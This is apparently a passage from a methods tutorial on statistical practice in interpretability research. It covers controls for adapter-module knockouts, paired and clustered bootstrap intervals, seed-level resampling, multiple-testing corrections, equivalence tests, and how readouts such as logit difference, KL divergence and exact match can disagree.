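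Eftekharizadeh's scrambled direction may also have too much in common with the direction it controls for. The fitting procedure combines real activation changes caused by switching the cue, and scrambling the labels only alters how it combines them. The resulting direction cannot point reliably from one option to another, but it still lies among directions that respond to the cue, so erasing it could remove real information about the cue. The figure of 61% to 76% is therefore strong evidence against an effect specific to the two options compared, but weaker evidence against any use of the cue. Rotating only the output side of an adapter update has the same limitation, because the control keeps whatever the module learned about when to respond.

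The right control depends on how specific the claim is. In the oracle experiment, if the claim is that modules in layers 18 to 23 hide *leaf* in particular, an oracle trained on the *moon* model is a good control, because it has had similar training without that word. But if the claim is that those modules hide secret words in general, the *moon* oracle may have learned some of the same suppression. Using it as the control would leave out the fall in accuracy from 94% to 71% that came with training on a model with a different secret word, and count only the further fall to 35% for the same word. For the broader claim, the researcher should knock out the same layers in the oracle trained on the unmodified model.

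## Confidence intervals: what to resample and what to compare with zero

Even with the right control, a knockout effect is an average over a limited set of prompts, usually measured on one adapter or a few. Other prompts or another training run would have given a different number. A confidence interval shows how much the number could plausibly have varied, but it covers only the sources of variation the researcher includes.

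### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates chance variation by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data the researcher already has. For a knockout of the modules in $S$, it has four steps:

1. Run each of $n$ prompts with the full adapter on and again with $S$ off, and subtract the second score from the first. The average of these differences is the knockout effect $N(S)$.
2. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the same $n$, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will come up several times and others not at all.
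3. Average the differences for the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose five prompts, far fewer than a real experiment needs, give differences of 10, 5, 20, 0 and 5 points, which average 8. If one draw contains the first prompt twice and leaves out the second, its differences are 10, 10, 20, 0 and 5, which average 9.

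The paired bootstrap resamples prompts, keeping each prompt's two scores together. This helps because some prompts are harder than others whether or not the module is on. If the scores have a standard deviation of 30 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between conditions, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 19. With two unrelated sets of prompts, this would rise to about 42, making the interval more than twice as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for comparing two language models on the same questions. It also considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many independent questions, where the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is enough. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

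The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose confidence interval has no simple formula, such as the share of the total adapter effect that disappears in a knockout, $N(S)/T$. Within each draw, the researcher should divide the average knockout effect by the average total effect, rather than average the single-prompt ratios. Suppose the total effect is 50 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the knockout effects are 10 and 3. The average of the two ratios is 1.6, while the ratio of the averages is 0.25. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced extreme scores on single prompts largely to ratios of this kind, and the problem was worse where the behaviour itself was weak. Sun and colleagues' transplant score is also an average of single-prompt ratios, so a few prompts with small denominators could dominate it.

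If the confidence interval for a knockout effect excludes zero, the effect is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts, provided the prompts were sampled independently from the kind the claim is about. The effect may still be small or come from a minority of prompts. In the five-prompt example, half of it comes from one prompt. The interval also doesn't show that the effect depends on what the module learned, or that another adapter would behave the same way.

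### One adapter or a training recipe

Suppose a researcher trains three adapters with the same recipe and changes only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training examples. The researcher tests each adapter on a different set of 200 prompts, 600 in all. Knocking out the same module lowers the mean score by 12 points in the first adapter and 3 in the second, and raises it by 1 in the third. The score changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 50.

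| Resampling unit | Effect and 95% interval | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|
| The first adapter's 200 prompts | 12 (5.1 to 18.9) | This adapter, on new prompts |
| All 600 prompts | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | The average of these three adapters, on new prompts |
| The three training seeds | 4.7 (−11.9 to 21.2) | The average adapter this recipe would produce |

For the second row, the standard error is $50/\sqrt{600} = 2.04$. For the third, the standard deviation of 12, 3 and −1 is 6.66, so the standard error is $6.66/\sqrt{3} = 3.84$. The multiplier for the third row is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three values estimate the spread poorly.

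The second interval is correct for its own claim but misleading as evidence that the recipe puts the behaviour in this module, because 600 prompts contain no information about a fourth adapter. Adding prompts would keep narrowing the second interval but would narrow the third much less.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact from the procedure that produced it. Many published conclusions about BERT, an early language model, rested on a single released copy, so Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples seeds and test examples separately, both with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. It suits studies in which every adapter answers the same prompts, because an unusually favourable set of prompts would raise all the effects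 together, and resampling seeds alone would not reveal this.

No bootstrap can make up for having very few seeds. Averages resampled from 12, 3 and −1 always lie between −1 and 12, so the bootstrap interval over seeds is −1 to 12, about 40% as wide as the one in the table. A bootstrap interval over seeds also excludes zero whenever all the results have the same sign. If a recipe had no average effect and positive and negative results were equally likely, this would happen a quarter of the time with three seeds and one time in 16 with five.

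*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA with a variant called PivotLoRA on five shared seeds in each of seven settings. All seven bootstrap intervals for the difference exclude zero. The smallest gain is 0.032, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.047. Allowing for the small number of seeds would make that interval about 1.6 times as wide, or roughly 0.003 to 0.061, so even the smallest gain is probably real, though its interval would only narrowly exclude zero.

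Results can vary more across models and tasks than across seeds. The intervals for LoRA-Norm in the previous section come from resampling 18 adapters, three seeds for each of six combinations of model and task. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* reports that the average gain on the trained task was between 3.9 and 4.3 points for every set of seeds. Across the six combinations, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 10.4 points. The combinations are therefore the better unit for a claim about new models and tasks, and their six averages give a gain of 4.1 points with an interval of about 0.5 to 7.7.

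Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle experiment uses five secret words, but its claim about layers 18 to 23 is meant to apply to other words too, so the unit of analysis here is the word. The effects are averaged as logarithms because they are multiplicative. Switching off those layers multiplied the probability of the secret word by 2.1 on average (interval 1.5 to 3.1), so the increase is unlikely to be due to the choice of words. But this increase was 1.2 times the one from switching off layers 12 to 17 (interval 0.9 to 1.6), so five words are too few to show that the later layers matter more.

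### Related prompts and repeated answers

Prompts are often related. A researcher might write 20 templates and fill each with ten names, or translate one question into ten languages. Ten prompts from one template usually carry less information than ten unrelated prompts, so a bootstrap that resamples prompts individually produces an interval that is too narrow.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

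$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of prompts, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall average. For a knockout, the scores are the paired differences. If scores within a cluster rise and fall together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each problem in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test.

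If a test set has 20 templates of ten prompts each, and differences from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean difference is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent. The standard error is 1.9 times as large. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole templates.

The choice of templates can affect which part of a mechanism an experiment measures, as well as how precise the estimate is. Wu and colleagues looked, one prompt at a time, for the connections that GPT-2 small uses to make a verb agree with its subject. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap in connections within each group and almost none between them. An experiment that used templates from only one group would miss half of the mechanism, even if its estimate were precise.

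Generated text adds another source of chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the researcher samples $K$ answers to each prompt and averages them, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt's true average score and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between answers to prompt $i$. More answers reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating all $nK$ answers as independent would wrongly shrink the first term as well.

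If the readout is the probability of a single token, the researcher can read it directly and the second term disappears. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between prompts. For a true-or-false test with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, always taking the more likely answer triples the variance between questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered intervals for such results.

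### The interval for the difference from control

A mediation claim depends on specificity, so the interval to compare with zero is the one for the difference between the tested effect and the control effect. Suppose knocking out the module lowers a score by 8 points (interval 2 to 14) and the control lowers it by 5 (interval −1 to 11). The difference is 3 points. Each standard error is about 3.06, so if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3.06^2 + 3.06^2} = 4.33$ and the interval for the difference is −5.5 to 11.5. This interval includes zero, so the results don't establish that the effect is specific, even though the module's interval excludes zero and the control's doesn't.

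If the researcher runs both interventions on the same prompts, the estimates will usually be correlated, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1SE_2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects across prompts. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the interval to −3 to 9, and one of 0.9 to about 0.3 to 5.7. The same two published intervals could therefore go with a clear specific effect or with none. Readers can't tell which unless the study reports the interval for the difference, which takes one more subtraction per prompt before the bootstrap.

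Random controls are also a resampling unit, because one random update may happen to do more damage than another. A study with 1,000 prompts but only one random control can estimate that control's effect precisely, but not the effect of random controls in general. The researcher should draw many controls and include the variation between them in the confidence interval. Another option is to rank the tested effect among the control effects. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, with $B$ random controls the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 controls are enough to get just below 0.05.

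Some readouts can't usefully be compared with zero. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* ranked 448 modules by KL divergence, which is never negative. Any module that changes the output on some prompts therefore has a positive average effect, so a bootstrap interval for that average will nearly always exclude zero. The useful comparison is with the divergence that a matched control causes.

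### Searching 252 modules

Bersia and Gaintseva's adapter has 252 modules. If none of them had any effect and a researcher computed a 95% interval for each, about 13 intervals would exclude zero by chance ($252 \times 0.05 = 12.6$). Those modules would appear to have real effects, and someone could probably find a plausible but false explanation based on the layers they are in.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recreates this problem in a language model by correlating the activations of a BERT model with random weights with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Testing many directions in many layers produces several correlations with $p < 0.05$, although the model has learned nothing. The paper deliberately doesn't correct for the number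 of tests. According to the paper, such a correction would probably remove these results.

Family-wise corrections limit the chance of even one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 252 modules it requires $p < 0.05/252 \approx 0.0002$, so each interval extends 3.72 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. A test based on ranking against random controls would need 5,039 controls to reach that level. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) applies the correction to a few tests at a time, raising the confidence level of its intervals from 95% to as much as 98.75%.

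Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and finds at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/252$, the next with $0.05/251$ and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value that misses its threshold. The choice between the two affected a result in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning (updating every weight) for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Training LoRA to write a reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, which was significant under both corrections across 13 comparisons. This gain was 2.73 points larger than the one for full fine-tuning, and that difference was significant under Holm's correction but not Bonferroni's.

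Both methods allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests. Modules tested on the same prompts have correlated effects, and a researcher can account for this correlation by using the same resampled prompts for all 252 modules in each draw. For each draw, the researcher records the largest deviation of any module from its original estimate, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations replaces 3.72 and is usually smaller.

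False-discovery corrections instead limit the expected share of false findings among all findings. Suppose 20 of the 252 modules have real effects and an uncorrected test detects 80% of them. It will report 16 real modules and about 12 false ones, so over 40% of the list will be wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

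$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{252} \times 0.05.$$

It then accepts the first $k$ modules. On average, at most 5% of such findings are false if the tests are independent or positively related. This suits a search for candidates to study further, but a family-wise correction is better for a claim that one named module mediates a behaviour.

Corrections limit false findings but leave the selected estimates too large. If all 252 effects are zero and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the largest estimate will be more than 8 points on average. Selected estimates also tend to be too large when the effects are real, because a module is more likely to rank first when chance has exaggerated its effect. Alderete and colleagues had this problem when they searched for a better learning rate and scored the candidates on their test data. The apparent gains were 1.04 to 1.34 points, but picking the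 best rate on the test data could alone have produced a gain of 1.03 points. They then moved the selection to separate validation data.

The same remedy works for modules. The researcher chooses them on one set of prompts, fixes the list, and measures their effects and their controls' effects on a second set. This removes the exaggeration, and the correction needs to cover only the modules tested on that second set. The intervals aren't always narrower, because measuring on only half the prompts makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large. Testing ten chosen modules separately gives slightly wider intervals than a Bonferroni correction for all 252 on the full data. Testing the ten as a single group gives an interval about a quarter narrower than that correction does.

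The prompts used to choose the modules and the prompts used to test them must not share templates or include duplicates. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples in a published dataset also appeared in its training data, and removed them. For a claim about a training recipe, the researcher should also choose the modules on adapters trained with some seeds and test them on adapters trained with others.

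### Whether the same modules come up again

A confidence interval for each module's effect doesn't show whether repeating the search would select the same modules. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this for circuit discovery, which looks for the connections between a model's components that a task depends on. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, repeated the whole search on each, and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They did this for three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

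The average Jaccard index was 0.561. Two lists of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54, so nearly a third of the list changes from one sample to the next. The larger Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2. Much of the instability comes from variation in the effects of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A small change in the averages can then push a connection above or below the cut-off.

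Freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts gave higher overlaps, 0.790 and 0.799. This is surprising because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The procedures may have differed in some other way, so a circuit may change less with new data than the overlap of 0.561 suggests.

The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. On a task that involves completing a date range with a later year, two settings of the same method found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an overlap of only 0.086. Yet the circuits had almost the same error rates, 0.20 and 0.19. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour well may therefore not be the only one that does.

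Wu and colleagues showed that better scoring can reduce part of the variation. The standard approximation changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and averages the gradient along the way, which assumes that each activation changes at a steady rate. Their version weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves at that step. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with their version as with the standard method, and often more. Their version can't remove the variation that comes from templates using different circuits.

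Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, though they stress that the figure is tentative. Rankings may be steadier for an adapter with 252 modules, because a circuit has far more possible connections, but the check is just as easy to run. The researcher repeats the selection on each bootstrap sample and counts how often each module appears. If two redundant modules keep replacing each other, each may appear only half the time while their layers appear every time. The evidence would then support a claim about those layers but not about either module.

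### Results that don't exclude zero

An interval that contains zero may mean that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small to find it. The minimum detectable effect helps to distinguish these. It is the true effect that an experiment would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%, and for a 95% interval it is

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE.$$

With 200 prompts and differences with a standard deviation of 50, $\delta$ is 9.9 points. A module with a true effect of 5 points would give an interval excluding zero less than a third of the time. Reducing $\delta$ to 5 points would take 784 prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt can also reduce $\delta$. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For a claim about a recipe, the number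 of seeds limits how small an effect can be detected. With a standard deviation of 6.7 points between seeds, as in the three-seed example, detecting an average effect of 4.7 points would take at least 16 adapters.

To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest effect that would still count as negligible, and afterwards checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Researchers conventionally use a 90% interval because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

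Alderete and colleagues adopted a strict reporting rule for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, with a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy in either direction. They treat the two methods as equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, as not equivalent if it lies entirely outside, and the result as inconclusive if the interval crosses a boundary. They report an inconclusive result only as a bound on the size of the difference, together with the minimum detectable effect.

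In the study's main test, with 15 seeds for each method, full fine-tuning was 2.06 points better than LoRA (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95). The interval excludes zero but crosses the 2-point equivalence margin, so the result was inconclusive. After both learning rates were tuned, LoRA was ahead by 0.37 points (interval 0.00 to 0.75), and the methods counted as equivalent. The first result would have been "not equivalent" with a 1-point margin and "equivalent" with a 3-point margin, which is why the margin was fixed in advance.

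They also treat any difference smaller than its minimum detectable effect as a bound, even if its interval excludes zero. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, so this raises the requirement from 1.96 standard errors to 2.8, or from $p < 0.05$ to about $p < 0.005$. The rule will reject some real effects, but it avoids reporting estimates whose intervals only just exclude zero, which tend to be exaggerated in small experiments. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* has a simpler convention for results whose interval includes zero, describing the effect as "at most X points", where X is the end of the interval on the side of the expected effect.

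For a knockout, a sensible margin might be 10% of the total adapter effect. A result well inside that margin still only shows that the knockout has a small effect on average. A module could lower the score by 20 points on half the prompts and raise it by 20 on the other half, so the researcher should also look at the spread of the differences. The module could also have a redundant partner, like module 1 in the earlier two-module example. Knocking out module 1 lost only 6 points out of 80, which would fall within the 10% margin.

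## Agreement between different measures of the behaviour

A confidence interval describes the effect of a knockout on one measure of a behaviour. The same knockout may leave another measure unchanged or move it in the opposite direction, so a claim about the behaviour needs several measures, and the researcher has to know what each can detect.

### Winning games and following a rule

The ALFWorld experiment in *From LoRA to Language*, mentioned in the first section, shows how much can depend on this choice. Its rule was an arbitrary step the researchers added to every training game, in which the player types *inventory* just before the winning action. The table adds the results of keeping the adapter on in only certain layers, over the same 60 games. Its last column can be calculated from the other two.

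| Updates left on | Games won | Games won with the rule followed | Share of wins that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| MLP only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Attention only | 0.77 | 0.07 | 9% |
| Layers 0–8 only | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 only | 0.83 | 0.52 | 62% |
| Layers 19–27 only | 0.50 | 0.48 | 97% |

The base model wins 10% to 16% of such games, so the attention updates alone recover just over 80% of the adapter's gain in win rate. Someone who measured only wins would miss that the rule depends on the MLP updates.

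The conclusion about layers also depends on the measure. Layers 9 to 18 stand out on wins, but they lead layers 19 to 27 by only two games on the rule score. In the games it won, the model followed the rule far more reliably with layers 19 to 27.

The rule score counts only games that the model won, so it cannot exceed the win rate, and damage that makes the model lose games tends to lower both. The share of wins in which the model followed the rule avoids this problem, although it is based on fewer games. Small changes in the definition can greatly change the result. When the researchers wrote the rule into the prompt of the model without the adapter, the model typed *inventory* somewhere in 84.3% of games, just before the last step in 7.5%, and just before a winning step in 3.0%.

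### What each readout can miss

Some readouts use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

| Readout | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a token | How likely the model is to produce it | It barely rises once the token is nearly certain, and it also changes when unrelated rivals gain or lose |
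| Logit difference | Preference for one token over another | It can rise only because the other token became less likely |
| KL divergence | How far all the next-token probabilities moved | It counts every change, relevant or not |
| Token rank | A token's place among the candidates | It jumps at thresholds and can change among near-ties |
| Exact match | Whether the output equals a reference | Nearly right and useless outputs both score zero |
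| Benchmark score | The share of tasks solved | Gains and losses cancel out |
| Judge's rating | The quality of free text | The judge may be lenient or reward style |
| Probe | Whether information can be read from activations | The model may not use that information |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* favours logit difference when measures disagree, because components contribute to it roughly linearly and it is unaffected by anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. But general damage to the model can look like an improvement on this measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.60, and a knockout flattens its predictions to 0.05 and 0.10. The logit difference rises from −1.79 to −0.69, although the right answer is now half as likely. The damage does show up in the right answer's log-probability, which falls by 0.69.

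The two tokens also have to stay the same throughout the experiment. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), a study of models that route each token through a few specialised subnetworks, fixes both before intervening. Otherwise a different token could become the strongest rival partway through, and that switch would make the score jump. The study draws conclusions only about this readout, not about accuracy or the quality of generated text.

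Many answers take more than one token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 147 and 152 start with the same token, and a score based on the first token alone can't distinguish them. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, therefore adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

A keep-only test can also give a logit difference well above the full model's. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 3.48 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, so it was a poor match. Scores this high can occur when the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference.

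**KL divergence** would detect that mismatch, but it only shows that the outputs changed, not that the behaviour did. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) reports a case where equal changes in a related measure, entropy, came with very different changes in behaviour. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. An intervention meant to make a model default to Hindi scored 0.78 on that behaviour, while a control that changed entropy by the same amount scored 0.32.

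**Token rank** has the opposite weakness, because ranks can change when the probabilities hardly do. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) copied activations between prompts and found that the overlap between the five most likely tokens before and after copying fell to about 0.67 for the later layers. The KL divergence was about $10^{-8}$, which the study left out as too small to interpret. If that figure is right, no token's probability changed by more than about 0.007 percentage points, so the tokens that swapped places must have been almost tied. In that case, the fall in overlap is weak evidence of any change in what the model would write.

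**Exact match** can hide partial success. In another experiment in *From LoRA to Language*, an adapter had learned to convert commands into configuration files. An AI agent studied the adapter and wrote instructions for the base model. With these instructions, the base model produced 26.3% of files exactly, while the adapter produced 59.5% and the base model without them produced none. The instructions recovered 44% of the adapter's gain by this measure and 84% by a score that gives credit for each correct field.

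A benchmark score can stay the same even when many answers change. If a knockout corrects 15 of 200 answers and makes 15 others wrong, accuracy does not change. *Mechanist* (2026) therefore counts corrected and newly wrong answers separately.

Judges may disagree even about fairly concrete questions. *From LoRA to Language* used two language models to check which instructions from an original document appeared in a reconstruction, and they agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts. The best method recovered 43.7% of the instructions according to one judge and 61.5% according to the other, though both ranked the same two methods highest. A knockout compares two conditions, so a judge's leniency doesn't bias the comparison if it applies equally to both, but it would if the judge were more lenient towards a particular style and the knockout changed the style.

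Probes need a check that doesn't depend on their training, because a probe fitted to normal activations may fail on altered ones. *Encoded Early, Used Late* compared its probe with the change in direction of the final layer's activations. Both measures found a transition in the same early layers, so a faulty probe is unlikely to explain it, although neither shows that the text changed.

### Thresholds in generated text

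Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most likely token. Suppose a knockout lowers that token's probability from 0.60 to 0.46 and raises the runner-up's from 0.30 to 0.44. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02, yet the text stays the same. On another prompt, the two probabilities might go from 0.451 and 0.449 to 0.449 and 0.451. That tiny change produces a different token, and the rest of the answer may also differ because the model conditions on what it has already written.

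In the oracle experiment, switching off layers 18 to 23 doubled the probability of *leaf*. This doesn't show that the oracle would now output *leaf*, because another word could still be more likely. To find out, a researcher would have to generate answers and count how often they are *leaf*.

Probability exaggerates some effects in a similar way, though more smoothly. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 50% to 88%. Two modules that contribute equally to the logit can therefore appear to have very different effects if a researcher tests them on prompts with different starting probabilities.

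Thresholds also hide the size of a change. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures the effects of patching by logit difference, by the confidence the model states, and by how often its first token changes. The last measure counts a drop in stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.75 as one changed token, the same as a drop from 0.85 to 0.15.

Greedy output can change without any intervention. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can alter the last digits, and graphics cards may add in a different order when they process several prompts together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this changes the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of card type, number of cards and batch size, and found that the top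 two tokens in reasoning models often have nearly equal probabilities. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed almost all the variation.

A knockout study should run both conditions on the same hardware with the same batches. Running the fully adapted model twice with different batch sizes also helps. If 4% of answers change between those runs, a knockout that changes 5% is very little evidence that the removed modules mediate the behaviour.

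### Why agreement helps, and how often chance produces it

Each of the mistakes above mostly affects one kind of measure. Flattened predictions can raise a logit difference while lowering the right answer's log-probability, and a lenient judge has no effect on an exact-match score. An artefact of one measure seldom moves the others in the same direction, so when several measures agree, an artefact is a less likely explanation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends computing many metrics for this reason, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run.

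Agreement in direction is much weaker evidence against chance. If a knockout has no average effect and three readouts are independent, each is equally likely to come out positive or negative. The probability that all three have the same sign is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%,$$

or 12.5% if the researcher named the direction in advance.

Readouts from the same runs are rarely independent. For averages over many prompts, which are roughly normally distributed, the probability becomes

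$$P(\text{same sign}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho_{12} + \arcsin\rho_{13} + \arcsin\rho_{23}\right),$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the effects on readouts 1 and 2 across prompts, and the other correlations are defined in the same way. If all three correlations are 0.5, the readouts share a sign by chance half the time. At 0.9 they do so 78% of the time.

Different measures of the same effect can be highly correlated in practice. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) changed models' written reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and measured the effect on their answers in three ways, including the changes in probability and log-probability. Correlations between the measures ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 across four kinds of change. Three measures correlated as these were would all have the same sign by chance 67% to 78% of the time.

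Agreement between probability, log-probability and logit difference adds little evidence beyond what any one of them provides. Agreement between a token-level measure, a count of completed tasks and a judge's rating is stronger evidence because these measures have fewer sources of error in common. Each measure still needs its own uncertainty interval, since effects in the same direction could all be no larger than chance would produce.

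### Patching conclusions that changed with the metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In GPT-2 XL, they looked for the token positions at which MLPs help recall facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They changed the subject's name, restored the original MLP activations at one position, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times as much total effect as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the name with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the middle tokens did by logit difference.

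Probability also missed an attention head known to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. The altered prompt had already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. This head scored only −0.022, although logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against using probability.

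The same floor affects keep-only tests of adapters. With all of an oracle's modules off, the probability of *leaf* is already close to zero. Turning on only the modules in layers 18 to 23 could not visibly lower it, even if they strongly suppress the word. A measure based on logits could still show the suppression.

Later comparisons differ on whether the choice of measure matters. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) tried three patching metrics and found no significant difference in the paths they revealed, but all three were computed from the same two logits. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) builds medium-sized models by mixing layers from a large and a small model. Choosing the layers by KL divergence or perplexity gave much better models than choosing them by the similarity of final activations. KL divergence was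 the most consistent, especially for generated text.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether common metrics give the better of two circuits the better score. They compared circuits of equal size that automated searches had found in language models. To score a circuit, they replaced the signals outside it with signals from other prompts and measured how closely the output matched the full model's. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, in one task, an acceptable one. The circuit that did worse on this check got the better score in 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with the difference in probabilities.

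When Geng and colleagues included tests that replaced signals from outside the circuit with averages and zeros, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. If all three had KL divergence's error rate and their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 3%. The metrics share a source of error. Replacing the outside signals changes the circuit's input, so a circuit that handles unusual input well may score better than one that more closely resembles the normal model. Restoring some of the normal signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.

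Most of the 1,354 shared mistakes were small, with only 144 involving a loss of five percentage points or more. Some of the smaller ones may reflect noise in a check that used 100 prompts. But the experiment shows that agreement between readouts can't rule out a problem with the intervention itself. If a knockout damages the rest of the model, the damage may affect every readout.

### What to do when readouts disagree

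Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by naming a primary readout before the experiment, as Eftekharizadeh did when fixing the conditions for a positive result. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) repeated 100 rankings made by language models to see whether they stayed the same. The full ranking matched in 78% of cases, the top item in 95%, and the order of individual pairs in 98.6%. The researchers had set a threshold of 99% for full rankings in advance, so the models clearly failed. If they had chosen the metric afterwards, they could have described the same rankings as almost perfectly stable.

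The primary measure should be the one closest to the behaviour in the claim. If the claim is that modules make a model follow a rule, this means counting how often the model follows the rule in generated text. Logit difference is more useful for the earlier search because it detects partial effects that don't change the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* similarly recommends continuous metrics for exploration and accepts accuracy for confirmation.

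The other readouts then serve as checks. A reasonable requirement is that none shows a reversal, meaning an interval entirely on the opposite side of zero from the claimed effect. An interval that includes zero is inconclusive and doesn't count as a reversal. With ten independent secondary readouts and no real effects, there is a 22% chance that at least one 95% interval will show a false reversal, so a long list of readouts needs the corrections for multiple tests described earlier.

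All the readouts should also come from the same intervention. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes in how components are removed can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. If a probability is measured under one kind of removal and a benchmark score under another, the two may disagree because the removals differ, not because the readouts do.

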